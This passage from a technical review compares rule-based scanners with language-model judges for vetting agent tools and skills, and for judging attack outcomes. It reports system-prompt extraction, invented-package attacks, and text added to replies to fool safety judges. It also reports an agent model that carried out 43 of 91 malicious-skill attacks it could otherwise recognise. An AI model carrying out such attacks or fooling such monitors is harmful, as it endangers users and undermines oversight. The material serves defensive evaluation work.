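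The auditor's middle verdict, "suspicious", covers risky behaviour whose intent it can't establish with confidence. A "malicious" verdict requires clear hostile intent or behaviour that can directly cause harm. For example, if a script fetches its destination address from a server at runtime, the model can't judge that address because it isn't in the package. Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that an assessment is valid only if its evidence is sufficient for the property in question, and that reading code can't establish how a deployed agent behaves.

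### ToolGuardian: facts first, verdicts second

AI-Infra-Guard's model gathers facts and judges them in one process, so it is hard to tell which of the two steps caused a mistake. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) separates them. It turns evidence about a tool into facts, then passes the same facts to three alternative decision methods: logical rules, a conventional program with risk scores and thresholds (the heuristic), and a language model.

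The logical rules use answer set programming (ASP), in the same notation as the credentials example. The author writes facts and rules, and a program called a solver works out which conclusions follow. Each consistent set of conclusions is an answer set. As with a scanner's patterns, the verdicts are repeatable and a reviewer can trace them.

ToolGuardian collects evidence at four levels, each added to the one before:

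| Level | Facts it can supply | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Declared functions and intended use | The tool's provider writes it and may mislead |
| System calls | Files opened, network connections and programs started during a run | A connection may be normal or a theft |
| Mock execution | Requests sent, types of data accessed and changes made, using imitation services | Untested branches stay hidden |
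| Source analysis | Behaviour that no test triggered | It may flag code that never runs, and it requires the source |

ToolGuardian also records differences between levels as facts. For example, if a tool's description doesn't mention network access but the tool sends a request during mock execution, ToolGuardian records an undeclared network access. The rules then determine how to handle the mismatch.

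A tool then goes through two kinds of decision. Vetting happens before anyone uses the tool and doesn't depend on a task. It either rejects the tool or admits it with restrictions, with a warning or freely. Runtime authorisation then allows or blocks a particular call, based on the facts about the tool and facts about the task, such as whether the task permits network access.

Ravindran and Deochake illustrate the difference with two harmless tools, one that reads a database and one that updates projects on GitHub, a service for sharing code. The example's vetting rules admit both tools because neither one combines reading sensitive data with sending data out. At runtime, the agent reads database records and then updates a GitHub project. The task permits each call, but a rule about sequences blocks the workflow because a sensitive read comes before an external update and no exception allows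 data to flow between them. If a fact recording such an exception were added, the rule would allow the same two calls.

### Rules, heuristics and a language model on the same facts

Ravindran and Deochake tested vetting on 16 tools, eight harmless and eight malicious. They made the malicious ones by adding harmful behaviour to real open-source tools while leaving the descriptions unchanged. Each decision-maker judged every tool at all four levels of evidence, making 64 decisions in total. The language model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the number of malicious and harmless tools rejected, inferred from the published scores.

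| Evidence | Logical rules | Heuristic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 malicious, 5 harmless | 5 malicious, 5 harmless | None |
| With system calls | 5 malicious, 0 harmless | 5 malicious, 0 harmless | 2 malicious, 0 harmless |
| With mock execution | 6 malicious, 0 harmless | 6 malicious, 0 harmless | 6 malicious, 0 harmless |
| With source analysis | 7 malicious, 2 harmless | 8 malicious, 5 harmless | 7 malicious, 2 harmless |

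Given only the tools' descriptions, the logical rules rejected harmless and malicious tools at the same rate, so a rejection did not indicate whether a tool was malicious. The language model rejected none. Once mock execution supplied facts about the tools' behaviour, all three decision-makers judged 14 of 16 tools correctly. On this small set, better facts mattered more than the choice of reasoning method.

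More evidence didn't always help, because source analysis exposed powerful functions in harmless tools as well as malicious ones. The logical rules and the language model both rejected a legitimate terminal controller because its code could start programs, run code and capture the screen. The code could do these things, but the policy gave too little weight to why a terminal controller would have such functions.

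The scores also don't show how often harmless tools were restricted, because they count "admitted with restrictions" as an admission. At the level with the best score, the logical rules restricted all eight harmless tools and admitted none freely. The two malicious tools that were not rejected got a restriction or a warning, so the restriction did little to distinguish them from the harmless ones.

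All three decision-makers got all 20 scenarios in the runtime test right, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result shows that the programs carry out the intended policy, not that the policy would work elsewhere.

They then removed parts of the policy while keeping the facts the same:

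| Decision-maker | Correct | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the full policy | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model without explicit rules | 15 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Heuristic without rules about sequences | 16 of 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Heuristic with further rules removed | 12 of 20 | 2 | 6 |

The published scores imply that 14 of the 20 scenarios should be blocked, so a checker that blocked everything would get 14 right. The language model without explicit rules got only one more right, and it wrongly blocked four of the six permitted scenarios. The model had all the facts about the tools and the task, but it wasn't told which combinations the policy forbids. Facts about behaviour don't replace the kind of judgement expressed in `needs` and `may_receive`.

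Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A solver that receives a wrong rule, lacks an exception or works from an incomplete fact will produce the same wrong verdict every time. They recommend testing the rules on scenarios written by independent authors, and deliberately altering rules to check whether the tests detect the changes. In their experiments, running the solver took almost no resources, but people had to spend time choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules and defining exceptions for legitimate behaviour.

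### Creed: testing what developers assume

Some verdicts depend on background knowledge that neither a description nor a trial run supplies. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, try to get this knowledge from a language model. Their method, Creed, looks for security flaws in ordinary software by inferring what the developer assumed. It uses a single prompt and doesn't run the code.

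Take a sign-in function from PolarLearn, an open-source application. Creed analyses it in four steps:

1. It identifies the action. The function returns the same error for an unknown user and for a wrong password.
2. It infers the assumption behind the action, namely that an attacker can't tell the two cases apart.
3. It checks whether the assumption is reasonable. Here it is, because identical errors are standard practice.
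4. It looks for conditions that would break the assumption. The function does extra work when the user exists, so the response takes longer and reveals which accounts are real.

In another example, a function in the content-management system PublicCMS cancels a payment after checking only that the payment belongs to the right site and has the right status. Those checks aren't enough, because belonging to the same site doesn't entitle a user to cancel someone else's payment.

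Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 functions with publicly recorded flaws, sampled at random from recent disclosures and checked by hand. They classed 40 of the flaws as semantic and the other ten as memory errors. For 21 of the 40 semantic flaws, they found no general pattern that conventional static analysis could use.

General patterns can't catch the 21 cases, but rules written for a specific application might. For PublicCMS, it would be easy to write a rule that only a payment's owner may cancel it. A general scanner couldn't apply that rule because it has no information about whether the application has payments, whether they have owners or which variable identifies the owner.

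Creed found and correctly explained 39 of the 50 flaws, including 15 of the 21. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 34 of the 50 and 12 of the 21 when it reasoned at length without Creed's steps. Most of the ability to find such flaws therefore came from the model, and the steps improved it modestly. The flaws were honest mistakes in ordinary software, so the figures don't measure how well the method would find deliberate harm in agent skills.

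Creed also raised false alarms because it lacked facts. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function by hand and judged 37 of 50 to be real flaws. In ten of the other 13 cases, Creed had correctly described how the function could fail, but the failure was prevented by code elsewhere in the program, which was not part of Creed's input.

Even a scanner that read the whole program would lack some of the facts it needs. Creed missed a flaw in a file-sharing function that let users share files they weren't allowed to download. Whether such sharing is a flaw depends on the application's policy. Liu and Böhme conclude that a checker needs that policy as an input, along with a statement of whom the application trusts.

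## How language-model judges compare with rules

A language model can often work out what a tool is for without a list of purposes, because it can interpret the text, while a rule can only search it. LLM judges outperform rules in most tests, but the margin ranges from slight to very large, depending on the model, the material and the instructions.

### From a file to a verdict

A judge typically works in five steps, and each step can lose information that the verdict needs.

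1. A program selects what the model will read and may shorten it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, asked models to find the decisive mistake in logs of failed agent runs. They cut each step of a log at 1,500 characters, which shortened 268 of the 1,099 steps.
2. A developer writes the criteria. Burton, Shala and Das, in *LLM as a Judge*, describe judges built at the security company Trend Micro, whose instructions define what counts as a successful attack. A judge may overlook a harm that its criteria leave out.
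3. The model compares the material with the criteria. It can draw on its training, but it has to guess at any fact that is in neither the material nor the training.
4. The model returns its verdict in a fixed format that other software can process. The Trend Micro judges give a reason and then "true" or "false", which forces a doubtful case into one of two answers. The software may also fail to read the reply.
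5. A threshold turns the verdict into an action. SkillSpector's confidence threshold, for instance, can remove a correct finding because the model was hesitant.

### Tools that an agent doesn't need

One *CatchBench* test compares rules with a language-model judge on 1,187 agent configurations. Each configuration describes an agent's task or role and lists the tools it may use. Both the rules and the judge have to flag tools that the task doesn't require, because extra tools give a mistaken or hijacked agent more power than it should have. Of the 6,734 tools listed, 2,893 (43%) count as excess.

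Five rules look for excess tools by comparing words. The permissions rule infers from the verbs in the task how much access the agent needs, and flags tools that grant more. The functionality rule compares the subject of the task with the subject of each tool, ignoring generic words. Three narrower rules look for words associated with particular risks, such as access to sensitive data, that the task doesn't call for. A combined scanner flags a tool if any of the five rules does.

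Suppose an agent's task is to summarise support tickets. The permissions rule would flag a tool that deletes tickets, because summarising only requires reading. The functionality rule would flag a tool that opens payroll records. It might also flag a harmless tool called `get_case`, because "case" and "ticket" are different words. If the words in a task don't match any in the rules, for example because the task is in another language, the rules default to read-only access and flag too much.

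The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It listed the tools each task needed, and any tool not on the list counted as flagged.

For 661 of the configurations, two other language models supplied the labels, and a tool counted as excess only if both flagged it as unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues kept Llama out of the labelling so that it wouldn't be scored against its own labels. On the 656 of these configurations that every method judged, the two labelling models had F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.955, while Llama had 0.703. Part of this gap is automatic, because a model that helped make the labels must have flagged every tool labelled as excess, which gives it perfect recall.

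### F1 and the score for flagging everything

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A checker that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*, so its F1 is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). With a base rate of 43%, this is 0.601. A checker needs a higher F1 than this to show any skill at telling the two kinds of tool apart.

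| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 43.0% | 100% | 0.601 |
| Permissions rule | 50.4% | 50.6% | 0.505 |
| Functionality rule | 53.8% | 79.6% | 0.642 |
| All five rules combined | 51.1% | 91.0% | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 59.4% | 83.9% | 0.695 |

The judge's score covers 1,182 configurations. The combined rules scored 0.648 on the same set, about 0.05 lower than the judge (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.02 to 0.07). The judge found fewer of the excess tools than the rules did but raised fewer false alarms. Either checker would annoy its users, because the published figures imply that the rules flagged about 66% of the tools that agents needed and the judge about 41%.

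The minimum F1 score depends on the base rate, so scores from different collections aren't comparable. If only 0.3% of the tools were excess, flagging every tool would score 0.006.

An earlier version of *CatchBench* gave the judge an F1 of 0.659 and concluded that it did no better than the rules. The change came from a fault in the software that read the judge's replies. The software accepted a tool's name only if the spelling matched the configuration exactly, so it discarded five replies over differences such as an extra space and recorded that the judge had flagged nothing in those cases. The floor of 0.601 does not explain the change, since it applies equally to both methods.

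One of the five was a server with 622 tools, of which 337 were excess. Those 337 made up almost 12% of all the excess tools in the collection. Zhao and colleagues now exclude the five configurations when scoring the judge, which raises its recall from 74.1% to 83.9% and its F1 to 0.695.

### Where the judge's lead comes from

The overall scores combine sources with very different labels, and the judge did not win on all of them.

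| Source of configurations | Source of labels | Flag everything | Combined rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agents | Two language models | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n workflows | Two language models | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | Two language models | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent attack tests | Attackers' tools count as excess | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent coding runs | Tools unused in a run count as excess | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
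| Synthetic examples | Planted excess tools | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

Two of the judge's four wins provide little evidence about its reasoning. In the InjecAgent configurations, the tool that the user needed always came first, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest got a perfect score without using any names. In the synthetic examples, the planted tools differ from the others in surface features that the rules already detect.

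The result for MCP servers is sensitive to whether the one server with 622 tools is included. The judge's score excludes it, and without it, flagging everything scores 0.640, about 0.10 below the judge. The judge's advantage is clearest on CrewAI, but the two models that labelled CrewAI's tools agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ of 0.49).

On the n8n workflows, the functionality rule alone scored 0.514, well ahead of the judge. On SWE-agent, the judge did worse than flagging everything. The labels may partly explain this, because a tool that an agent didn't use in one run may still be necessary in another. The results from the six sources support a modest advantage for this judge on some kinds of configuration. Llama 3.3 is an older model, so the results don't show how a current one would do.

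### AgentTrap's static comparison

The gap is much larger in *AgentTrap*, where several static scanners examined the skill packages for 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks before any agent ran them.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, static | Rules | 26 of 91 (29%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| MalBench, static | Rules | 31 of 91 (34%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| MalBench with a judge | Rules and a language model | 44 of 91 (48%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
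| SkillScan | Rules and a language model | 50 of 91 (55%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| AgentTrap's own judge | Language model | 80 of 91 (88%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

The best scanner that used only rules made 31 detections. SkillScan, the strongest outside scanner, made 50, but it includes a language model. The two MalBench versions give the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of adding a language model. The version with one flagged 13 more malicious packages and four fewer harmless ones.

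The harmless tasks make this a fairly demanding test. *AgentTrap* took them from the same pool of skills as the malicious tasks and chose work that requires powerful tools, such as browser automation, so a scanner that flagged every powerful skill would have raised many false alarms.

The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Its prompt drew on observed attacks involving the OpenClaw agent and on the team's expert analysis of how skills might attack an agent. The team also used expert analysis to choose the benchmark's attack methods, so the prompt may have described much the same attacks that the judge then had to find. The judge's recall of 88% shows how well a model with a well-informed prompt can detect familiar attacks, but it probably overestimates recall on attacks the team hadn't thought of.

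Two false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. On the hypothetical hub where 0.3% of skills are malicious, these error rates would give a precision of about 6%, but across the 95% range for the false-positive rate alone, precision could be anywhere from 2% to 35%.

GPT-5.4-mini also served as the agent carrying out tasks in the benchmark's main test. With a minimal set of tools, it completed 43 of the 91 attacks and explicitly blocked none. In the other 48 runs, it either never reached the attack or left no evidence of the harmful step. The same model recognised most of the malicious packages when asked only to judge them, but carried out many of the attacks when asked to help a user. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge reviewed the whole package and the agent read what it needed for the task. Still, being able to recognise an attack evidently doesn't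 ensure that a model will block it when nobody has asked it to look for one.

### When the answer lies outside the text

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. Burton and colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 to recommend installing a Python package called `mlj`. MLJ is real machine-learning software, but it is for the Julia language and wasn't available from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

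As the judge, GPT-4 received this response and a description of what an invented package is, but failed to identify `mlj` as one. It also missed other invented packages for Python and Go.

The solution was to have a language model extract the package names from a response and a program look up each one in the registry for its programming language. If the registry has no such package, the program marks the name as invented. A newer judge might correctly classify `mlj` as not being a Python package, but training can't give a model the registry's current contents. The lookup only shows that a package exists, so an invented name passes if an attacker has already registered it.

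Burton and colleagues found a similar problem with leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. They used an attack to extract a Llama model's system prompt, then asked GPT-4o whether the attack had worked. GPT-4o didn't detect the leak because it had no copy of the original prompt to compare with the response, but it did once they supplied one. An exact text match would have missed the leak because the leaked text was worded differently.

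The system-prompt example doesn't isolate the effect of the missing information. In the failed attempt, GPT-4o was using criteria written for malicious code. The successful attempt had both the original prompt and new criteria, and either could have helped. Both examples are single demonstrations from a company that sells AI security products, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

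### Code vulnerabilities

Researchers have compared language models with rules for longer on ordinary code, where the task is to find mistakes an attacker could exploit. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, tested three language models and three static analysis tools on ten C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, including hard-coded passwords and outdated packages.

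| Tool | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 0.797 |
| Mistral Large | Language model | 0.753 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Language model | 0.750 |
| Snyk Code | Static analyser | 0.546 |
| CodeQL | Static analyser | 0.386 |
| SonarQube | Static analyser | 0.260 |

The models' lead came from higher recall, but they also raised more false alarms, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest false-positive ratio of the six tools. All three models tended to give the wrong line or column for a problem, so developers have to spend time locating it even when the finding is correct. Gnieciak and Szandala conclude that these weaknesses limit the use of language models on their own in safety-critical audits.

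The projects were tiny, at 3,500 to 5,500 characters each, so a whole project fitted into a single prompt. They contained roughly one vulnerability for every 700 characters. Real software has far more harmless code for each vulnerability, so there are more chances for false alarms.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) uses more realistic conditions, comparing five specialised detectors based on language models, two general-purpose agents and four conventional static analysers on whole projects. The detectors based on language models found more vulnerabilities that other tools missed, but both they and the conventional analysers raised many false alarms. At best, about 9% of findings were wrong for C and C++ and 32% for Java.

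Static analysers can also be very noisy on real code. *RealVuln* (2026) cites a report in which Ghost Security classified 91% of 2,166 findings as noise, a precision of 9%. *RealVuln*'s own test collection has 796 labelled findings and 120 traps, so researchers can measure false alarms as well as detections.

The format of a test can determine its result. *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested tools on isolated fragments of code. The static analyser Bearer identified none of the vulnerabilities and NodeJSScan identified less than 1%, while the best language model, GPT-4o mini, identified 34%. Both analysers work by following data through a complete project, and a fragment contains almost nothing for them to follow. The result shows that language models are more useful when only a fragment is available, but not that they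 are better at checking whole programs.

### Cost, speed and repeatability

A language-model judge costs more to run when it reads more text. Gnieciak and Szandala list GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens in 2025. At about four characters per token, reading one of their small projects would cost less than a cent. Reading a codebase of a million tokens would cost $2 per scan, not counting the model's answer, so 33 scans would cost about as much as a month of SonarQube's $65 team plan. A company that scans its code after every change could reach that number in a day or two. DeepSeek V3 cost about a seventh as much per input token, but it has a smaller context window of 64,000 tokens, so the company would have to split the same codebase into at least 16 parts.

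A smaller judge can reduce the cost. Burton and colleagues trained a model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on more than 1,000 responses labelled by people. They report that it recognised successful attacks about as accurately as GPT-4. The training and test examples covered the same kinds of attack, so the small model's accuracy may fall more than GPT-4's on new kinds.

Rules are also much faster, as SkillSpector's scan times showed. A judge's delay matters little for a hub that checks each skill once, but an agent that had to wait for a judge before every command would be hard to use.

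Repeatability is also a problem outside SkillSpector's language-model pass. When Zhao and colleagues twice asked Claude Opus 5 to find the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed agent runs, it named a different step the second time in nine of them. Its accuracy was 45.2% both times, so the changes didn't affect the overall score. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer for six of the runs, and its accuracy went from 47.6% to 50.0%. Finding a mistake in a log is a different task from judging whether a skill is safe, but the results show that current models can still give different answers to identical input.

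*CatchBench* deals with this by publishing the judges' saved answers, so anyone can recalculate the scores without running a model. A hub could likewise save each verdict and reuse it until the skill changes. This would keep the verdict stable but would not make it more likely to be right.

### Model, context or prompt

A judge may outperform a set of rules because of the model's ability, information not available to the rules, or a prompt that suits the test. The comparisons above often change more than one of these at once.

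The failed-run test in *CatchBench* gives the best view of model ability, because 11 models received the same logs and question, and people had labelled the correct answers. GPT-5.5 found the decisive mistake in 45% of the runs, and Amazon's small model Nova Micro found it in 13%. The best method without a language model found it in 21%, more often than three of the 11 models did. Whether a judge beats a simpler method can therefore depend on the model.

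Language models seem to have the biggest advantage over rules when the checker has to extract facts from raw text. On AgentTrust's 189 held-out actions, where the checkers read the commands themselves, most of the models were far more accurate than the rules. In ToolGuardian's small test, a separate step had already turned each tool's behaviour into facts, and rules and a language model used those facts equally well. This pattern would explain why the rules in *CatchBench* struggle with synonyms, but the AgentTrust and ToolGuardian tests are too different to confirm it.

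Extra information can help any kind of checker. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, precise descriptions of a project's own programming interfaces substantially improved detection by both language-model tools and conventional analysers. If only the language-model tools had received these descriptions, the improvement would have looked like an advantage of language models. Similarly, the decisive step in the Trend Micro case was a registry lookup, a list check that any rule-based scanner could perform.

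The way a model is questioned also affects its results, for some models more than others. Zhao and colleagues compared asking a single question about the whole log with asking a series of questions that repeatedly halved the range of suspect steps. GPT-5.5 dropped from 45% with the single question to 42% with the series, while Qwen3-32B dropped from 35% to 13%. The second method also cut off each step at 900 characters instead of 1,500, so missing text may explain some of the drop.

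It is unclear why *AgentTrap*'s own judge flagged 30 more malicious packages than SkillScan. The judge may have had a better model, a better prompt or a prompt that anticipated the attacks. Running SkillScan's prompt on GPT-5.4-mini would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. Measuring how much the team's knowledge of the benchmark improved the judge's prompt would require testing that prompt on attacks that another team collected after it was final.

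## How language-model judges fail

A judge that does well on one test collection may still be unreliable elsewhere. One way to check is to change something that shouldn't affect the correct verdict. If the judge's verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. A stable verdict is weaker evidence, because the judge may have made the same mistake twice.

### Flip rate and Cohen's kappa

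The flip rate is the share of a judge's verdicts that change after an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict. If a judge correctly calls 200 responses unsafe, then calls 10 of them safe after someone adds a line of commentary to each, the flip rate is 5%. Some of those flips may be chance, because many judges also change their verdicts on identical input. If 2% of verdicts change when the judge is rerun on the same input, the edit accounts for about 3 percentage points of the flip rate.

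Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected if each judge gave its usual mix of verdicts at random,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here are two pairs of judges that each review 100 skills:

| | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
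| Second pair | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the first pair, each judge calls half the skills unsafe, so they would agree on 50% of skills by chance. In the second, each judge calls five skills unsafe, with no overlap. They would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of skills by chance, slightly more than their actual 90%. Two judges that call almost everything safe will agree most of the time, even if they never call the same skill unsafe.

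### Responses from adversarial testing

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of labelled responses and then use it to score responses to attacks, which can be very different text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges remain accurate on such text. It applied five common attack methods to four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. People labelled 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful.

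The four judges were models specialised in safety classification: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. On balanced sets of harmful and harmless responses, they did little better than chance. Three had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Changing the threshold for classifying a response as harmful would not have helped much. On responses from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's area under the curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where random scores would give 0.5.

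Accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. When the harmful requests were not disguised, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A developer who validated the classifier on one model's responses could not assume it would be as accurate on another's.

The near-random result applies only to responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled only those. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals and a judge gets all of them right but only half of the other 100, its accuracy is still 95%. So near-random performance on the flagged responses is consistent with the high agreement that earlier studies found on easier material.

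Attack tests depend on the responses that the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If a judge reports that 80% of attacks worked but only half of its flags are correct, the corrected rate is 40%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

That attack generates up to 10,000 responses per request and counts as a success if the judge flags any of them. Suppose all 10,000 are harmless and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000. If its errors are independent, it will raise about ten false alarms and almost certainly report a success. Requiring several flagged responses gives more confidence that at least one is harmful. With a precision of 30% and independent errors, that chance rises from 30% with one flag to 83% with five.

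The size of the problem is uncertain. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. If the counts are right, StrongREJECT was correct in only 22% of the cases it flagged. The labelling standard may also explain some of the errors. Annotators counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A judge trained under another definition might reasonably call the same response safe.

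As a partial solution, *A Coin Flip for Safety* selects the 41 types of request the judges did best on, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but a hub can't restrict its judge to skills that are easy to classify.

### The same response under different criteria

A judge may be consistent about one kind of harm but not another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models judged the same pairs of requests and responses, answering six yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether the response was safe and whether it contained enough warnings.

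Three hundred of the English pairs concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people. The other 56 concerned violence and other overt harms. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses. The table shows how often the judges agreed, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which works like Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two judges.

| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
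|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% (α = 0.40) | 95.5% (α = 0.90) |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% (α = −0.04) | 92.0% (α = 0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% (α = 0.19) | 90.2% (α = 0.78) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82.2% (α = 0.13) | 80.6% (α = 0.52) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% (α = 0.54) | 77.2% (α = 0.52) |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 85.4% (α = 0.19) | 53.8% (α = 0.03) |

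On the safety of advice, the judges' 74% agreement was no better than chance. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it in regulated fields. The other judges mostly called it safe. Either answer could be right under some policy, so the judges disagreed partly about standards, which the question didn't specify.

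Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be no help in finding unsafe responses. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave identical safety verdicts on the advice responses in all six languages tested, apparently because it gave every response the same verdict.

Other judges changed their verdicts when only the language changed. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts on advice matched across translations 80% of the time. In one case, Gemini called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe even though it also lacked them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini's verdicts and found that it recognised appropriate content better than missing content. This weakness would matter for a skill scanner when the problem is an omission, such as a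 skill that never asks for the user's consent.

The study also used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each advice response in ten ways. Across these versions, Gemini's safety verdicts matched 78% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's matched 85% of the time. Not every changed verdict is clearly an error, because some paraphrases made the endorsement stronger or more cautious. A confident recommendation to take out a loan may be less safe than a hedged one, even if both contain the same facts.

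### A policy in different words

A developer who writes a policy for a judge must choose one of many wordings with the same meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether this choice affects the verdict. The study used 500 logs of agents' actions from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two collections with human safety labels. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other models judged between 200 and 300.

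A language model rewrote the safety policy by changing its sentence structure, substituting synonyms or moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked the rewrites on six points, including the policy's scope, exceptions and threshold for risk, and accepted only those that all three considered equivalent. To measure chance variation, Weng and colleagues also ran each judge three times with the original policy. They then tested a change in the policy's meaning on 200 ASSEBench logs, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. This change should shift verdicts from unsafe to safe.

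| Judge | Changes between identical runs | Extra flips after equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The middle column subtracts the changes between identical runs, so a negative value means rewriting the policy caused no more flips than repeating it. Three judges had a clear excess of flips, while GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Moving exceptions to the front had the largest effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1%. For Gemini, changing the sentence structure had a larger effect, at 10.4%, which exceeds the maximum of 9.1% given in the paper's abstract.

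Rewording a policy does cause errors, but judges change their verdicts far more often when its meaning changes. Switching to a lenient policy produced 516 flips across the five judges, all but one from unsafe to safe. Gemini, the judge most sensitive to wording, flipped more than four times as often for changes in meaning as for changes in wording, and DeepSeek about 20 times as often. These figures contradict Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart.

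Even a flip in the right direction may be a mistake. People labeled half of the main ASSEBench sample differently under strict and lenient standards. If the 200 logs in this test had the same mix, a judge that followed the human labels would have flipped about 50% of its verdicts. DeepSeek, which flipped 70.5%, would then have flipped too many, and Claude Haiku, which flipped 32%, too few.

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewrite of a log whose human labels are clear. Between 18% and 43% of each judge's flips were unreasonable, but these figures are not corrected for chance. Three of the five kinds of rewrite in the experiment were equivalent and half of the ASSEBench logs were clear, so about 30% of random flips would be unreasonable, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 31%.

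This weakens the Policy Invariance Score, the single score that Weng and colleagues propose. The score runs from 0 to 1, with deductions for extra flips, flips in the wrong direction and unreasonable flips. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70, and was labelled "fragile". Its whole deduction came from its share of unreasonable flips, since it had no extra flips and none in the wrong direction. The separate measurements are more informative than the combined score.

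The ranking of the judges changed under a second, differently structured policy, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest extra flips among the original four judges to the most. A developer therefore has to test a judge with the policy that the judge will use. Gemini often failed to return a verdict in the requested format. Counting every such failure after an equivalent rewrite as a flip would raise its figure from 7.6% to 26.6%.

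### The same content in a different presentation

The cleanest test adds text around the material and changes neither the material nor the policy. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attack results. Half were harmful and half were refusals, according to the collection's own classifier. They placed fixed text before or after each unaltered reply. Six additions were meant to make harmful replies seem safe, and three to make refusals seem dangerous.

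The flip rate here covers only replies that the judge had classified correctly before the addition. The table gives each language-model judge's highest rate across the nine additions.

| Judge | Highest flip rate | Changes on repeated input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
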